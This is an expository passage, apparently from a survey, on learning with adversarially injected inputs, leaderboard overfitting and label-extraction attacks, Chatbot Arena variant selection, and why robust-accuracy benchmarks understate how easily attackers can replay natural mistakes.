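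They tried a simple version on handwritten letters. The attacker took the first misclassified example of each of eight letters and made 3,000 near-copies of each, changing one pixel by at most 4 brightness levels out of 256. The other half of the test batch was ordinary letters. SelectiveNet, a neural network that learns when to abstain but doesn't use the test batch to do so, was wrong on 0.02% of the ordinary letters it answered and 76.78% of the time on the attack. The second figure presumably covers only the near-copies, since the network was almost never wrong on the other half of the batch. The simple version trained a second classifier to tell the batch from the training data and abstained on examples that were clearly from the batch. With a suitable threshold, it made few errors and few needless abstentions. However, eight clumps of near-identical images are about as easy to detect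 as an attack can be, and an attacker who spread the copies out would be a harder test.

### One example at a time

A face recognition system at a door has to respond to each visitor on arrival rather than wait for a batch of 100,000. Goel and colleagues study a learner under this constraint. In each round, the attacker either allows a randomly drawn ordinary example or injects any input they like, and the learner isn't told which. The learner answers or abstains, then sees the correct label. Wrong answers are always penalized, but abstentions are penalized only on ordinary examples.

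Abstention solves the problem of the real-valued cutoff. The learner answers only when every cutoff that fits the labels so far gives the same answer, so it never makes a mistake. An attacker who keeps submitting numbers from the gap where these cutoffs disagree gets only abstentions. Ordinary examples rarely land in that gap. Of n ordinary examples, only the two nearest the true cutoff, one on each side, would be in doubt if the learner had seen all the others. The chance that the latest one is in doubt is therefore at most 2/n, and the expected number of abstentions on ordinary examples over T rounds is at most about 2 log T.

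For richer classes, a learner that predicts only when it is certain abstains too often. If the correct rule may block several separate intervals, for example, the learner would abstain nearly always, because almost any unseen number might lie in a tiny interval that hasn't come up yet. The method of Goel and colleagues risks a mistake only when the mistake would greatly reduce its uncertainty. For each possible label, it calculates how much uncertainty would remain if that label were correct, using the probability that the remaining rules shatter a random handful of ordinary examples. If both labels would leave a lot of uncertainty, it abstains. Otherwise it predicts the label that would leave more, so a mistake shrinks the uncertainty by at least 40%.

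This learner makes at most d² log T mistakes and 6d needless abstentions on average, however many inputs the attacker injects. With d = 10 and T = 10,000, that is about 920 mistakes and 60 abstentions. *Tight Mistake-Abstention Tradeoffs for Sequential Prediction under Adversarial Injections* (Blanchard, Edelman and colleagues, 2026) improves the method by tracking handfuls of every size at once, which lowers the bounds to about 320 mistakes and 2 abstentions.

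Both results assume that the learner knows the distribution of ordinary examples exactly. Edelman and Goel (2026), in *Reliable Abstention under Adversarial Injections*, note that if the learner estimated the probabilities it needs in the obvious way, the number of samples required would grow like T raised to a multiple of d. For d = 10 and T = 10,000, even T^d is 10⁴⁰.

They also prove that a learner that doesn't know the distribution must do much worse. Their attacker divides the T rounds into about √T blocks, each with its own source of examples. Only one source is genuine, and the stream looks the same whichever one it is. If the learner abstains, there is about a 1/√T chance that the example is genuine, and if it answers, there is a similar chance that it is wrong. Over T rounds, the wrong answers and needless abstentions add up to the order of √T, even when the VC dimension is 1. In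 a million rounds that is on the order of a thousand errors, whereas a learner that knows the distribution makes at most 48 mistakes and about two needless abstentions.

Yu and Blanchard (2026), in *Distribution-Free Sequential Prediction with Abstentions*, gave the first guarantee for every class of finite VC dimension d when the distribution is unknown. Over T rounds, mistakes and needless abstentions both grow roughly like T^(3/4). Blanchard and colleagues then showed that, for any α from 0 up to 1, a learner can hold its mistakes to the order of T^α with needless abstentions of the order of dT^(1−α), and that no learner can do better on every class. Balancing the two gives about √(dT) of each.

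These general results cover only an *oblivious* attacker, who chooses all the injected inputs in advance. Someone who is screening is *adaptive*, using each answer to choose the next input. For adaptive attackers, Blanchard and colleagues have a guarantee only for classes with extra structure. One such class is the linear classifiers on p features, but the bound on mistakes includes a term of order p⁵ log⁵ T, where T is the number of rounds. With ten features and 10,000 rounds, this term exceeds six billion, ignoring constants, although the learner can make at most 10,000 mistakes. For now, the result therefore matters only for extremely long deployments.

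An exact replay doesn't work against these learners, because they receive the correct label after the first mistake. Attackers who keep finding new mistakes are harder to handle. But all of these learners need the correct label after a mistake. The known-distribution method of Goel and colleagues still works if the learner never receives the correct label after abstaining, and so do the later methods, with small changes. None of them has a version for a learner that doesn't receive the label after a mistake. Blanchard and colleagues motivate the setting with a processor that predicts which way a program will branch and soon gets the correct answer as the program runs. A weapon filter, however, gets the correct label for the rifle photograph only if somebody reports the mistake.

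### Attackers who cannot aim too narrowly

A different approach is to restrict the attacker. In *smoothed online learning*, the attacker chooses a probability distribution in each round and nature draws the input from it. Haghtalab, Roughgarden and Shetty (2021), in *Smoothed Analysis with Adaptive Adversaries*, require this distribution to be *σ-smooth*, which means that it gives no set of inputs more than 1/σ times its normal probability. They take the uniform distribution as normal, but *Oracle-Efficient Online Learning for Beyond Worst-Case Adversaries* (2022) notes that its results, at least, hold for any known distribution. If D is the data distribution and μ the attacker's, the condition is

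μ(A) ≤ D(A)/σ for every set of inputs A

At σ = 1 the attacker can only sample from D like an ordinary user, and a smaller σ gives the attacker more freedom.

Replay breaks this condition. If an attacker resubmits a photograph x, then μ({x}) = 1, so the condition requires D({x}) ≥ σ. With σ = 0.01, the photograph would have to make up at least 1% of normal uploads. If D is continuous, every single input has probability zero, and no positive σ permits replay. Slightly altered copies face the same limit, because they all lie in a small region around x, and that region must also have probability at least σ under D.

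The condition also limits how often an attacker can make a fixed model err. If A is the set of inputs that the model gets wrong and D(A) = r, the probability of an error in each round is at most r/σ, even if the attacker adapts. Haghtalab and colleagues use the same step in their proof, where A is the set of inputs on which two similar rules disagree. The table shows the r/σ bound for a fixed model with r = 2%.

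| Attacker | Largest σ that fits | Limit on the error rate |
|---|---|---|
| Samples like an ordinary user | 1 | 2% |
| Draws 5 fresh examples for each submission and sends the best | At least 1/5 | 10% |
| Sends a fresh random mistake every time | 0.02 | 100% |
| Replays one photograph | The photograph's own probability, practically zero | 100% |

Choosing the best of k fresh examples multiplies the probability of any set by at most k, so σ is at least 1/k. The attacker with a stockpile, who sends a fresh mistake every time, needs about 50 new examples for each submission, while an attacker who replays a mistake needs those 50 only once. The replaying attacker's first submission of the rifle photograph may well have come from a smooth distribution, but the second can't have, because the attacker has already settled on that photograph and no randomness is left in the choice. Replay therefore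 differs from every attack that stays close to sampling because it reuses an earlier search.

A learner that hears the correct labels does far better against smooth attackers than r/σ would suggest. Haghtalab and colleagues bound its *regret*, the number of mistakes beyond those of the best single rule in the class, by roughly

√(Td ln(T/(dσ))) + d ln(T/(dσ))

The bound depends on the VC dimension, so even real-valued cutoffs become learnable without abstention. Because σ appears only inside a logarithm, the bound barely changes when the attacker gains a lot of freedom. With T = 10,000, d = 10 and σ = 0.02, the bound is about 1,150, ignoring constants and smaller factors, while a fixed model could be wrong all 10,000 times.

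In their proof, every input a σ-smooth attacker submits also appears, with high probability, in a pool of independent random draws that is 1/σ times as large, up to logarithmic factors. Such a pool can't contain too many examples from any small region picked in advance, so the attacker's inputs can't either.

Whether real attackers are smooth depends on how their inputs reach the model. A camera adds a little noise each time it photographs the same face, but the pictures all fall in a small region. A file upload adds no noise, so nothing about the website in the weapon example makes its attackers smooth.

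### Where large neural networks break the assumptions

VC dimension is the first obstacle. Large image networks can fit randomly labeled training sets, which suggests that they nearly shatter the whole set. If so, d is at least as large as n, and for 50,000 training images Goldwasser and colleagues' limit on the error rate is above 500%. In practice, Rejectron would nearly always find a network that agrees with h on the training data and disagrees with it about most of the batch, so it would abstain on almost everything, including ordinary photographs. The simple classifier in the letter experiment avoids this problem, but it also lacks the guarantee.

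Mistake bounds hold for neural networks but are too large to be useful. A network with a billion 16-bit parameters has at most 2^(16 billion) possible settings, so a learner that predicts by majority vote over them makes at most 16 billion mistakes, but nobody could compute that vote. Goel and colleagues leave open whether an efficient algorithm exists for their setting, even for linear classifiers on well-behaved data.

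The theory also mostly assumes that some rule in the class labels every input correctly. Ambiguous photographs break that assumption, and work on noisy labels in the sequential setting has made little progress. *Adversarial Resilience against Clean-Label Attacks in Realizable and Noisy Settings* (2025), a thesis, handles randomly flipped labels only for cutoffs on an interval when the learner knows the distribution. It also corrects parts of Goel and colleagues' argument for unknown distributions.

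The r/σ limit applies to neural networks because it depends only on the model's test error. The repair in the five-round example also works for neural networks, since a developer can put a table of corrected answers in front of any network. Someone has to supply the correct labels, and the table stops only exact repeats. Retraining the network on the corrected photograph might also fix its answers to near-copies, but none of these theorems guarantees this.

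## Developers who query a hidden test set

Test error is a reliable estimate when the model and the test examples are chosen independently of each other. A developer who keeps scoring new models on one test set breaks this independence by using the scores to pick a model, which makes the test error too low. A test-set attacker also breaks it, by picking examples after seeing a fixed model's answers. Replaying misclassified examples makes the deployed model fail far more often than its test error suggests.

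The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) uses two models to explain the problem. The developers chose the first without any contact with the test set, so its score is a fair estimate. They built the second after seeing the first one's score, so some information about the test set has leaked into it. This *adaptive* reuse of the test set can lead to *overfitting*, in which a model scores better on the test set than on new data.

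Contests are a convenient place to study this. The organisers publish the test inputs but keep the labels secret. Contestants submit a list of labels, the website returns the list's accuracy, and a public *leaderboard* ranks everyone by their best score.

### Voting with random guesses

*The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) describes an attack that lets a contestant climb a leaderboard without a model. Suppose the test has 10,000 examples and two classes. A contestant submits 1,000 lists of random labels, each of which typically scores about 0.4 percentage points above or below 50%. The contestant flips every label in the lists that scored below 50%, which turns a score of 49.6% into 50.4%. The contestant then takes the majority label for each example across all 1,000 lists and submits the result.

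With n examples and k lists, the average distance between a random list's score and one half is 1/√(2πn). After the flipping, each list is therefore right about any given example with probability 1/2 + 1/√(2πn). That is a tiny advantage, but the majority vote adds up k of them. The expected number of correct votes is k/√(2πn) above half, and its standard deviation is about √k/2, so the average lies √(2k/(πn)) standard deviations on the right side. As long as that number is small, the normal distribution gives an expected score of about

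1/2 + (1/π)√(k/n)

For 1,000 submissions and 10,000 examples, this is 60%. The contestant's accuracy on new data is still 50%, because the lists contain only guesses. Blum and Hardt's version drops the low-scoring lists instead of flipping them, which leaves half as many votes and gives a score of about 57%. They prove that the gain is at least on the order of √(k/n).

The table compares the vote with two simpler methods on the same 10,000 examples. One is to submit random lists and keep the best. The other, the "linear scan", is to change one label at a time and check whether the score goes up or down. Feldman, Frostig and Hardt use it as a baseline in *The advantages of multiple classes for reducing overfitting from test set reuse*.

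| Submissions | Best single random list | Linear scan | Majority vote with flipping |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 51.3% | 50.5% | 53% |
| 1,000 | 51.6% | 55% | 60% |
| 4,000 | 51.8% | 70% | 69% |
| 10,000 | 51.9% | 100% | 79% |

Picking the best of many random lists gains almost nothing, however many are tried. The harm comes from combining the lists by vote, and even that isn't the best possible attack. As Feldman and colleagues recount, mathematicians have known since the 1960s that on the order of n/log n queries are enough to work out every label in a two-class test, and an efficient method for doing so now exists.

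### Leaderboards that reveal less

Kaggle, the best-known host of such contests, splits the test set in two. One part produces the public leaderboard, and the other stays hidden until the end and decides the winners. An attacker can still inflate the public score, but doing so doesn't help them win a prize. In a simulation by Blum and Hardt, 4,000 of 12,000 labels counted towards the public leaderboard. Without knowing which labels these were, the attacker used the vote to push the public score well above chance, while accuracy on the other 8,000 stayed near 50%.

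Their remedy, the Ladder, changes what the public leaderboard reveals. The Ladder stores the contestant's best score so far. If a new submission beats that score by more than a set margin, the Ladder rounds the new score, publishes it and stores it. Otherwise, it shows the old score again, and the contestant learns only that the submission was not a clear improvement.

This gives the attacker much less information for the vote. Among 1,000 random lists, only about seven or eight will set a new record even with no margin, so the attacker gets that many usable votes instead of 1,000. The proof also relies on limiting what the leaderboard reveals. If each improvement has to be at least one percentage point, the leaderboard can show at most about 100 of them, however many submissions it receives. The number of different histories a contestant could see is then small enough for the test set to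 be reliable on all of them at once.

For k submissions and n test examples, this limits the leaderboard's error to the order of (log(kn)/n)^(1/3). Ignoring constants, that is about 12 percentage points for 1,000 submissions and 10,000 examples, which is no better than the 10 points the vote gains against an ordinary leaderboard. After a million submissions, however, the limit rises only to 13 points, while an ordinary leaderboard would have revealed every label long before. Blum and Hardt also offer a version that sets the margin automatically by testing whether the new submission beats the old one by more than chance would explain. In their simulation, its bias stayed about as small as the bias from picking the best of k random lists.

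The Ladder has weak points. *Reducing overfitting in challenge-based competitions* (2016) reports severe overfitting when the test set is small. Extra accounts are another problem, since each one starts a fresh ladder. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) calculates that the test set must grow in proportion to the number of accounts one contestant holds. Blum and Hardt propose keeping one ladder for each rank on the leaderboard instead of one for each team, so that opening new accounts doesn't help.

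In *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (2015), Dwork, Feldman and colleagues consider a different user, an honest analyst who wants to check many ideas against the same *holdout*, or test set. The analyst has full access to the training data but can reach the holdout only through a program called Thresholdout. For each idea, the program computes the average result on both sets and compares the difference with a threshold plus a little random noise. If the averages are close, it returns the training average, so the analyst learns only that the holdout agrees. If they are far apart, it returns the holdout average with more noise added and deducts one from a fixed budget. It stops answering when the budget runs out.

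The technique of adding noise comes from *differential privacy*, a set of methods for publishing statistics without exposing any one person's record. If no single holdout example has much influence on the replies, nobody can use the replies to fit that example. Thresholdout can answer a number of questions exponential in the size of the holdout, provided that the number of ideas that fail the comparison is at most roughly the square of that size.

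Dwork and colleagues showed that an analyst can overfit a holdout set even with a procedure that many analysts would consider careful. They generated 10,000 training examples and 10,000 holdout examples, each with 10,000 attributes, and assigned labels at random, so no classifier could truly beat 50%. The simulated analyst kept attributes whose correlation with the label had the same sign on both sets, then combined the 500 strongest. The resulting classifier scored over 63% on the holdout. This procedure is nearly the same as the majority vote, with attributes in place of random lists, but the analyst wasn't trying to cheat. When the analyst accessed the holdout through Thresholdout, the reported accuracy was close to the truth. In a second test, 20 of the attributes carried some information, and the analyst still found a good classifier using Thresholdout. Both tests used looser settings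 than the proof requires, so they show that the method works on these data, but not that the guarantee applies.

### Why many classes blunt the attack

The attack is harder when a benchmark has more classes. With two classes, a low score is as useful as a high one because the attacker can flip every label. But learning that a guess is wrong still leaves 999 possible labels if there are 1,000 classes. Random guesses also score about 0.1% instead of 50%, so the attacker starts much further from a high score.

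Feldman and colleagues prove that an attacker who starts with no knowledge of the labels needs at least about m times as many queries with m classes as with two to achieve the same small gain. In their simulations of the vote, the number of queries grew slightly faster, roughly as m to the power of 1.2 or 1.3. *Optimal multiclass overfitting by sequence reconstruction from Hamming queries* (2019) later settled how the largest possible gain depends on the number of classes, queries and examples.

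A real attacker would start from a decent model, so they also attacked ImageNet, a benchmark of photographs in 1,000 classes, using a network that already classified 75.1% of the 50,000 test images correctly. They used the network's confidence in each label as a starting point for the vote and gained 0.42 percentage points after 5,200 queries. Attacking only the 10,000 images where its confidence was lowest raised the gain to 1.44 points. The best method gained 3.0 points by also restricting the choice for each image to the network's two highest-confidence labels, which turns the task back into a two-class problem. This attack takes a lot of work for a small gain, and a developer would not carry it out by accident.

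### What happened on real leaderboards

The best-known case of cheating involved the ImageNet contest, which allowed two submissions a week. The ImageNet organisers (2015) announced that a team from Baidu, the Chinese search company, had used at least 30 accounts to make at least 200 submissions between November 2014 and May 2015, including more than 40 in five days. Baidu had claimed an error rate of 4.58%, compared with 4.8% for Google and 4.94% for Microsoft, according to *Baidu caught cheating on supercomputer test*. *Rule breach gets Baidu team sidelined in AI contest* (2015) reports that the organisers asked the team to stay away for a year and said that comparing its results with other teams' would be unfair. Baidu then dismissed the team's lead scientist after finding that a team leader had told junior engineers to exceed the limit, according to the South China Morning Post's *Baidu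 fires scientist responsible for breaching rules in high-profile supercomputer AI test*.

The extra submissions may have helped Baidu very little. The contest scored entries on 100,000 hidden images, not on the 50,000 public ones that researchers often use as a test set. On 100,000 images, luck alone moves the score of such a model by about 0.07 percentage points. The rules would have allowed the team about 48 submissions in that time. The best of 48 equally good models with unrelated errors would look about 0.15 points better than it is, and the best of 200 about 0.18 points better. Picking the luckiest model would therefore on average add less than Baidu's lead of 0.22 points over Google, and the team could have had most of those 0.18 points within the rules. The real effects are probably smaller, because one team's models make many of the same mistakes. Tuning each model on the previous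 scores could have added more.

A direct way to look for overfitting is to collect a new test set. Recht and colleagues did this for CIFAR-10 in *Do CIFAR-10 Classifiers Generalize to CIFAR-10?* (2018) and for both CIFAR-10 and ImageNet in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), following the original procedures as closely as they could. Accuracy fell significantly on the new images, as it would if years of reuse had caused overfitting, but the models kept almost exactly the same order, and each point gained on the old test corresponded to more than a point on the new one. If the later models had owed their lead to overfitting, that lead should have shrunk on the new images. Recht and colleagues conclude that accuracy fell because the new images were slightly harder.

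That explanation leaves some doubt, since a new test set always differs a little from the old one. Werpachowski, György and Szepesvári (2019), in *Detecting Overfitting via Adversarial Examples*, avoid the problem by using only the original images. They shift correctly classified test images slightly until the model gets some of them wrong, then count those errors at reduced weight to correct for having searched for them. If the model is independent of the test set, the weighted count and the ordinary test error estimate the same quantity and should agree. If the model is overfitted, the ordinary test error is too low, and the weighted count should reveal this because the shifted images are new to the model. The method detected overfitting to the training set in every case they examined. It found no overfitting to the ImageNet test set in two widely used network designs, though it could have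 missed a small amount.

Kaggle's two leaderboards allow the same check in every contest. Blum and Hardt analyzed 1,785 submissions by 200 teams to a photo-quality contest. Errors were slightly higher on the public leaderboard than on the private one, the opposite of what overfitting would produce, but the difference was small enough to be due to chance.

In a contest on detecting the Higgs boson, however, which had nearly 2,000 participants, one team led the public leaderboard but finished eighth. *Machine Learning scientific competitions and datasets* (2020) describes how the team had adjusted its parameters semi-automatically to raise its public score, which produced a sharp peak in that score that did not appear on the private data. *Kaggle Chronicles* (2025) shows several contests with large gaps between public and private scores, and *MLE-bench* (2024), which tests AI agents on old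 Kaggle contests, uses the private leaderboards because submissions sometimes overfitted the public ones. A drop in rank is weaker evidence of overfitting when the private set is small. On *MS MARCO* (2021), a benchmark for search engines, the top public entry ranked third or fourth on average on private queries, but there were only 45 of those, compared with 5,793 public ones.

### Choosing among private variants

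On Chatbot Arena, visitors type a prompt, see replies from two anonymous language models and vote for one. The site turns the votes into ratings much like those of chess players. There are no fixed answers for developers to extract, but Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that a few companies still inflated their ratings. The site let them test many private variants of a model at once and publish only the one they preferred. Meta tested 27 before releasing Llama 4.

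This is the "best single random list" from the table, with votes in place of labels. Every rating depends partly on luck, so the highest of several is too high on average. Singh and colleagues showed this on the live site by entering the same model twice under different names. The copies received 1,069 and 1,052 points, with four other models between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,097 and 1,059, with nine models between them. Many of the researchers work at Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard, but the experiments are simple enough that this hardly matters.

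The size of the effect is less clear. The paper's simulation gives a gain of about 100 points from 10 variants in one passage and about 50 points from 20 in another. LMArena, which runs the site, objects in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that the 100-point figure has nothing to do with the real Arena. The ratings of the identical copies, which had margins of about 20 points either way, allow a rough check. If those margins are 95% intervals, the best of 27 identical models would gain about 20 points from luck. Any further gain has to come from real differences between the variants, and picking the variant that voters actually prefer isn't a statistical error.

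LMArena makes roughly this defence. The Decoder quotes its statement that if testing helps models suit "millions of people's preferences, that's a positive thing". LMArena also pointed out that it publishes a score only for the model a company releases. The programmer Simon Willison found that reply disappointing, and it misses the main point, since a company can release whichever variant scored highest. The published rating gains from luck only if it includes the votes that led to the choice, so the gain would vanish if the site discarded those votes and started again after the release. By September 2025, LMArena (2025) had a policy of listing only generally available models and logging changes to its method, but neither rule affects how a company chooses which variant to release.

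Private testing also gives developers data. Singh and colleagues estimate that Google and OpenAI each received about a fifth of all Arena prompts and votes. In their own training experiment, raising the share of Arena data from zero to 70% lifted a model's win rate from 23.5% to 49.9% on ArenaHard, a test built from similar prompts, with little benefit on other tasks. The score accurately reflected the model's improvement on Arena questions, but it doesn't support the conclusion people draw from it, that the model is better in general.

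### Why honest reuse does less damage

In the worst case, a developer takes a majority vote over random guesses, which raises the score only by extracting test labels. Honest developers don't do this. A developer who tries a new network design and keeps it because the score rose has learned one fact from the test set, and the design usually helps on new images too.

Luck also affects scores less when models are accurate. On 10,000 examples, the standard deviation of a score is 0.5 percentage points for a model that is right half the time, but about 0.2 points for one that is right 95% of the time. Developers also mostly compare models that make the same mistakes, and only the examples that one model gets right and the other gets wrong affect the comparison. Two models with 90% accuracy and unrelated errors would differ on 18% of the examples, and the standard deviation of the gap between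 their scores would be about 0.4 points. If they differed on only 4%, it would be 0.2 points or less. *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (2019) finds that image classifiers are highly similar, and that this makes a test set last longer in theory and in experiments. The paper leaves open why they are so similar and whether the same is true outside image classification.

Chatbot Arena has less of this protection. Votes between two good models are close to coin flips, which is when chance has the largest effect, and the ratings are so close together that a 17-point gap put identical copies of a model four places apart.

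## What benchmark measurements of fixed models show

A good test-set score is weak evidence of how a model will perform under replay, even when nobody has overused the test set. This is true of both test error and robust accuracy, the usual score for models meant to withstand attack. Robust accuracy measures how a model performs when an attacker chooses how to alter each photograph but the photographs themselves are chosen at random.

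### An average of worst cases

Gilmer and colleagues write out the metric that nearly all papers on perturbation defences use. Turned round so that higher is better, it is

robust accuracy = 1 − E₍x, y₎ [ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of 1(f(x + δ) ≠ y) ]

Here x is a photograph from the data distribution, y is its correct label and f is the model. The attacker adds a perturbation δ, whose size ‖δ‖ may not exceed ε. 1(…) equals 1 when the model is wrong and 0 when it is right, so the maximum is 1 if any permitted perturbation causes an error. E averages this maximum over random photographs from the distribution.

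Goodfellow calls scores of this kind "expectimax", because they take an expected value over the photographs and a maximum over the perturbations. If the attacker picks the photograph too, the average becomes a second maximum:

worst-case error = max over (x, y) of [ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of 1(f(x + δ) ≠ y) ]

A fixed model's worst-case error is always either 0 or 1. Leaving a photograph unchanged counts as a perturbation of size zero, so the error is 1 if the attacker can obtain one natural photograph that the model misclassifies.

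A real model shows how far apart the two measures can be. Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020), in *RobustBench*, set up a public leaderboard for defended image classifiers. They test each entry with AutoAttack, a standard combination of attacks that search for harmful perturbations. In spring 2026 the top CIFAR-10 model on RobustBench had an accuracy of 93.68% on unaltered images and a robust accuracy of 73.71%. Its results on the 10,000 test images therefore divide into three groups:

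- 7,371 images that it classified correctly despite every perturbation tried;
- 1,997 that it classified correctly until someone perturbed them;
- 632 that it got wrong as they were.

An attacker given a random image succeeds 26% of the time, but one who can choose the image can succeed every time by reusing any one of the 632 misclassified images.

Adversarial training mostly protects images that the model already classified correctly but that a perturbation could cause it to misclassify, which raises robust accuracy. To stop replay of natural mistakes, it would have to eliminate errors on unperturbed images, and it usually increases them.

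Certified defences have the same limitation, because a proof that small changes can't alter the model's answer is useful only if the answer is right. If a classifier mistakes a rifle for a broom, a certificate for that photograph proves that it will also mistake every slightly altered copy for a broom. This could help an attacker who holds a printed picture up to a camera, because each shot comes out slightly different. RobustBench lists one certified model, a five-layer network published in 2020. It has a proven robust accuracy of 32.24% but gets 55% of unaltered images wrong.

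### What the defence papers had in common

Gilmer and colleagues reviewed more than fifty papers, nearly all of which shared the rules built into this metric. They cite eleven papers whose defences raised the test error, and argue that these papers contain evidence against their own claims. Test error is the best unbiased estimate of how often a model fails on ordinary inputs, so a higher reported test error shows that the defence causes more of those failures.

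The test errors were also more trustworthy than the robust accuracies reported alongside them. Finding the most harmful perturbation is NP-hard in general, so no known efficient method always works. Researchers therefore run an approximate search and report the model's accuracy on the perturbations it finds. A poor search makes a model look more robust than it is. By 2018, three follow-up papers had shown that 18 defences were weaker than their inventors had reported.

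Some results were implausible even without a follow-up. A few papers reported that their models did better against attackers with full access than against attackers who saw only the outputs, which can't be right because an attacker with full access can do everything the other can. Gilmer and colleagues call this "hardness inversion" and treat it as a sign that the attacker's search for errors got stuck. Measuring test error involves no search, so this problem doesn't affect estimates of how soon a model will make a natural mistake.

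Gilmer and colleagues also looked for a real system whose attackers would have to obey the standard rules, but found no convincing example. Someone writing a computer virus doesn't start from a random virus and change it as little as possible. Someone who wants to get any forbidden picture onto a social network, whom they call a "content troll", can start from any forbidden picture. They recommend that researchers defending against a content troll treat every such picture as a possible starting point, which replaces the metric's average over starting points with a second maximum.

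The limit on perturbations excludes easy attacks even when the attacker can't choose the starting point. When Gilmer and colleagues tested the strongest defence then known for handwritten digits by changing only the background pixels, its accuracy fell to zero, although the digits stayed perfectly legible.

### How soon robust models make a natural mistake

RobustBench accepts only models that answer without randomness. Croce and colleagues explain that randomness often hinders the attacks used for testing without making a model much more robust. The rule also makes every mistake by a model on the leaderboard repeatable. If a model misclassifies a fraction r of natural images, an attacker who samples them needs 1/r tries on average to find a mistake and can then replay it. The rule would also exclude the kind of model Goodfellow wants researchers to build, one that keeps changing unpredictably.

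The table gives 1/r for entries from spring 2026. Robust accuracy means accuracy under perturbations that change each colour value by at most 8 steps out of 255 on CIFAR-10 and at most 4 on ImageNet.

| Model | Accuracy on unaltered images | Robust accuracy | Average tries to first mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| **CIFAR-10** | | | |
| Ordinary model | 94.78% | 0% | 19 |
| Top-ranked robust model | 93.68% | 73.71% | 16 |
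| Early adversarially trained model (2018) | 87.14% | 44.04% | 8 |
| Hybrid of ordinary and robust networks | 95.23% | 68.06% | 21 |
| Certified five-layer network | 44.73% | 32.64% | 2 |
| **ImageNet** | | | |
| Ordinary ResNet-50 | 76.52% | 0% | 4.3 |
| Robust ResNet-50 (2020) | 64.02% | 34.96% | 2.8 |
| Top-ranked robust model | 78.62% | 59.68% | 4.7 |

Between the first two CIFAR-10 rows, years of work on defences raise robust accuracy from 0% to almost 74%. The replay error rate over 10,000 submissions shows essentially no improvement, going from 99.82% to 99.85%.

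The hybrid model makes slightly fewer natural mistakes than the ordinary one, so robustness doesn't always have to reduce accuracy. But the hybrid combines two networks, each larger than the ordinary model in the table, and an ordinary model of the same total size would probably make even fewer mistakes.

*VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) measures the loss of accuracy more carefully by comparing 186 robust models from RobustBench with ordinary ones. When compared with ordinary models of exactly the same network design, the robust models were on average 7.9 percentage points less accurate on CIFAR-10, 14.0 on CIFAR-100 and 8.5 on ImageNet. Under a different, weaker limit on perturbations, the gap on CIFAR-10 was 4.0 points. The ordinary accuracies come from published papers and model collections, so differences in training may explain part of these gaps.

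Bunzel compares the lost accuracy to an insurance premium that a company might accept at 2 points but not at 10. For an attacker searching for a misclassified example, the ratio between the error rates before and after the loss matters more than the difference. Ordinary models in the CIFAR-10 comparison typically reach 96% accuracy. Losing 8 points triples their error rate from 4% to 12% and shortens the average search from 25 tries to about 8. On ImageNet, ordinary models already make many mistakes, so a similar loss shortens the search only from about 6 tries to 4.

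The gap is larger when robust models are compared with the best ordinary models of any design. The ten most robust CIFAR-10 models average 93.65% accuracy, so an attacker needs about 16 tries on average to find a misclassified image. The best ordinary model in Bunzel's comparison reaches 99.5%, which raises the average to 200. The extra 184 tries would matter little to a spammer but a lot to an intruder who risks arrest on every attempt.

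These averages assume typical images, but an attacker may be able to choose conditions in which the model does badly, for example by waiting for fog before taking a photograph. Croce and colleagues report results on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images with heavy simulated fog. The ordinary model classified 74.4% of them correctly, while three adversarially trained models classified 38.8%, 31.1% and 22.0% correctly. Adversarial training still helps on average across many kinds of image corruption.

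### Fewer mistakes, or mistakes that are harder to exploit

Goodfellow disagrees with his co-authors about what to do with a model that still makes mistakes. The main text of their paper favours reducing the volume of inputs that cause errors, as well as the test error, including on images with random noise and other distortions. Defenders rarely know exactly what attackers want or can do, so it makes sense to leave attackers fewer errors to exploit.

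Goodfellow argues that volume is usually irrelevant, using the fast gradient sign method as an example. The method calculates whether to make each pixel slightly lighter or darker to push the model towards an error, then changes all the pixels in one step. He says the resulting images occupy zero volume in the space of all possible images. Yet nearly all of them fool an undefended model, and anyone with the model can compute them. Conversely, most possible images look like static, and a model could misclassify a huge volume of static without giving an attacker anything useful.

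He considers how easy a mistake is to find and repeat, and whether other models share it. The second factor matters in a test-set attack only if the attacker screens examples on a different model. He also argues that developers should choose a model by approximating the conditions it will face, since it is usually unrealistic to assume either that no attacker will ever appear or that one is always there.

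The main text's best evidence is the artificial dataset on which an adversary could find errors at a test error below 10⁻⁸. It consists of points on two concentric spheres in a space with many dimensions, and the model has to tell which sphere a point is on. The geometry explains how such rare errors can be so close to everything else. Suppose that a model is wrong about a share μ of the points on a sphere of radius 1 in n dimensions. The errors are farthest from a typical point if they all sit together in one round cap, and even then the distance is only about

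|Φ⁻¹(μ)| / √n

where |Φ⁻¹(μ)| is how many standard deviations out one has to go on a bell curve to leave a share μ in the tail. With 500 dimensions, the formula gives the following distances. Two random points on the same sphere are about 1.41 apart.

| Share of points the model gets wrong | Distance from a typical point to the nearest error, at most about | Average tries by random sampling |
|---|---|---|
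| 2% | 0.09 | 50 |
| 10⁻⁸ | 0.25 | 100 million |
| 10⁻¹⁰ | 0.28 | 10 billion |

For networks trained on this dataset, the nearest error was almost as far away as their test error rate allowed, so the only way to make them more robust was to reduce that rate greatly. Gilmer and colleagues take this as support for their advice, though they add that nobody has shown the same limit for photographs. The results also support Goodfellow's point about findability, that the benefit of a lower test error depends on how the attacker searches. If the error rate falls by a factor of two million, an attacker who samples at random must search two million times longer, but one who can steer towards the nearest error has less than three times as far to go.

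### When a defence is worth its cost

Goodfellow's advice to approximate real conditions leads to a simple calculation. Suppose that a share q of all inputs comes from attackers. A defence adds a percentage points to the error rate on ordinary inputs and removes b points from the error rate on the attackers' inputs. It reduces errors overall if q × b is greater than (1 − q) × a, which means

q > a / (a + b)

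Gilmer and colleagues reproduce a comparison of this kind from Kannan, Kurakin and Goodfellow. One model is undefended, and another is trained by adversarial logit pairing (ALP), which encourages a network to give similar outputs for an image and its perturbed copy. ALP is worthwhile only if at least 7.1% of inputs come from attackers. This threshold implies that, on equal numbers of attackers' and ordinary inputs, ALP prevents about 13 errors on the attackers' inputs for each error it adds on the ordinary ones. A third model was not the best choice for any q, although it made fewer errors on ordinary inputs than ALP and fewer errors under attack than the undefended model.

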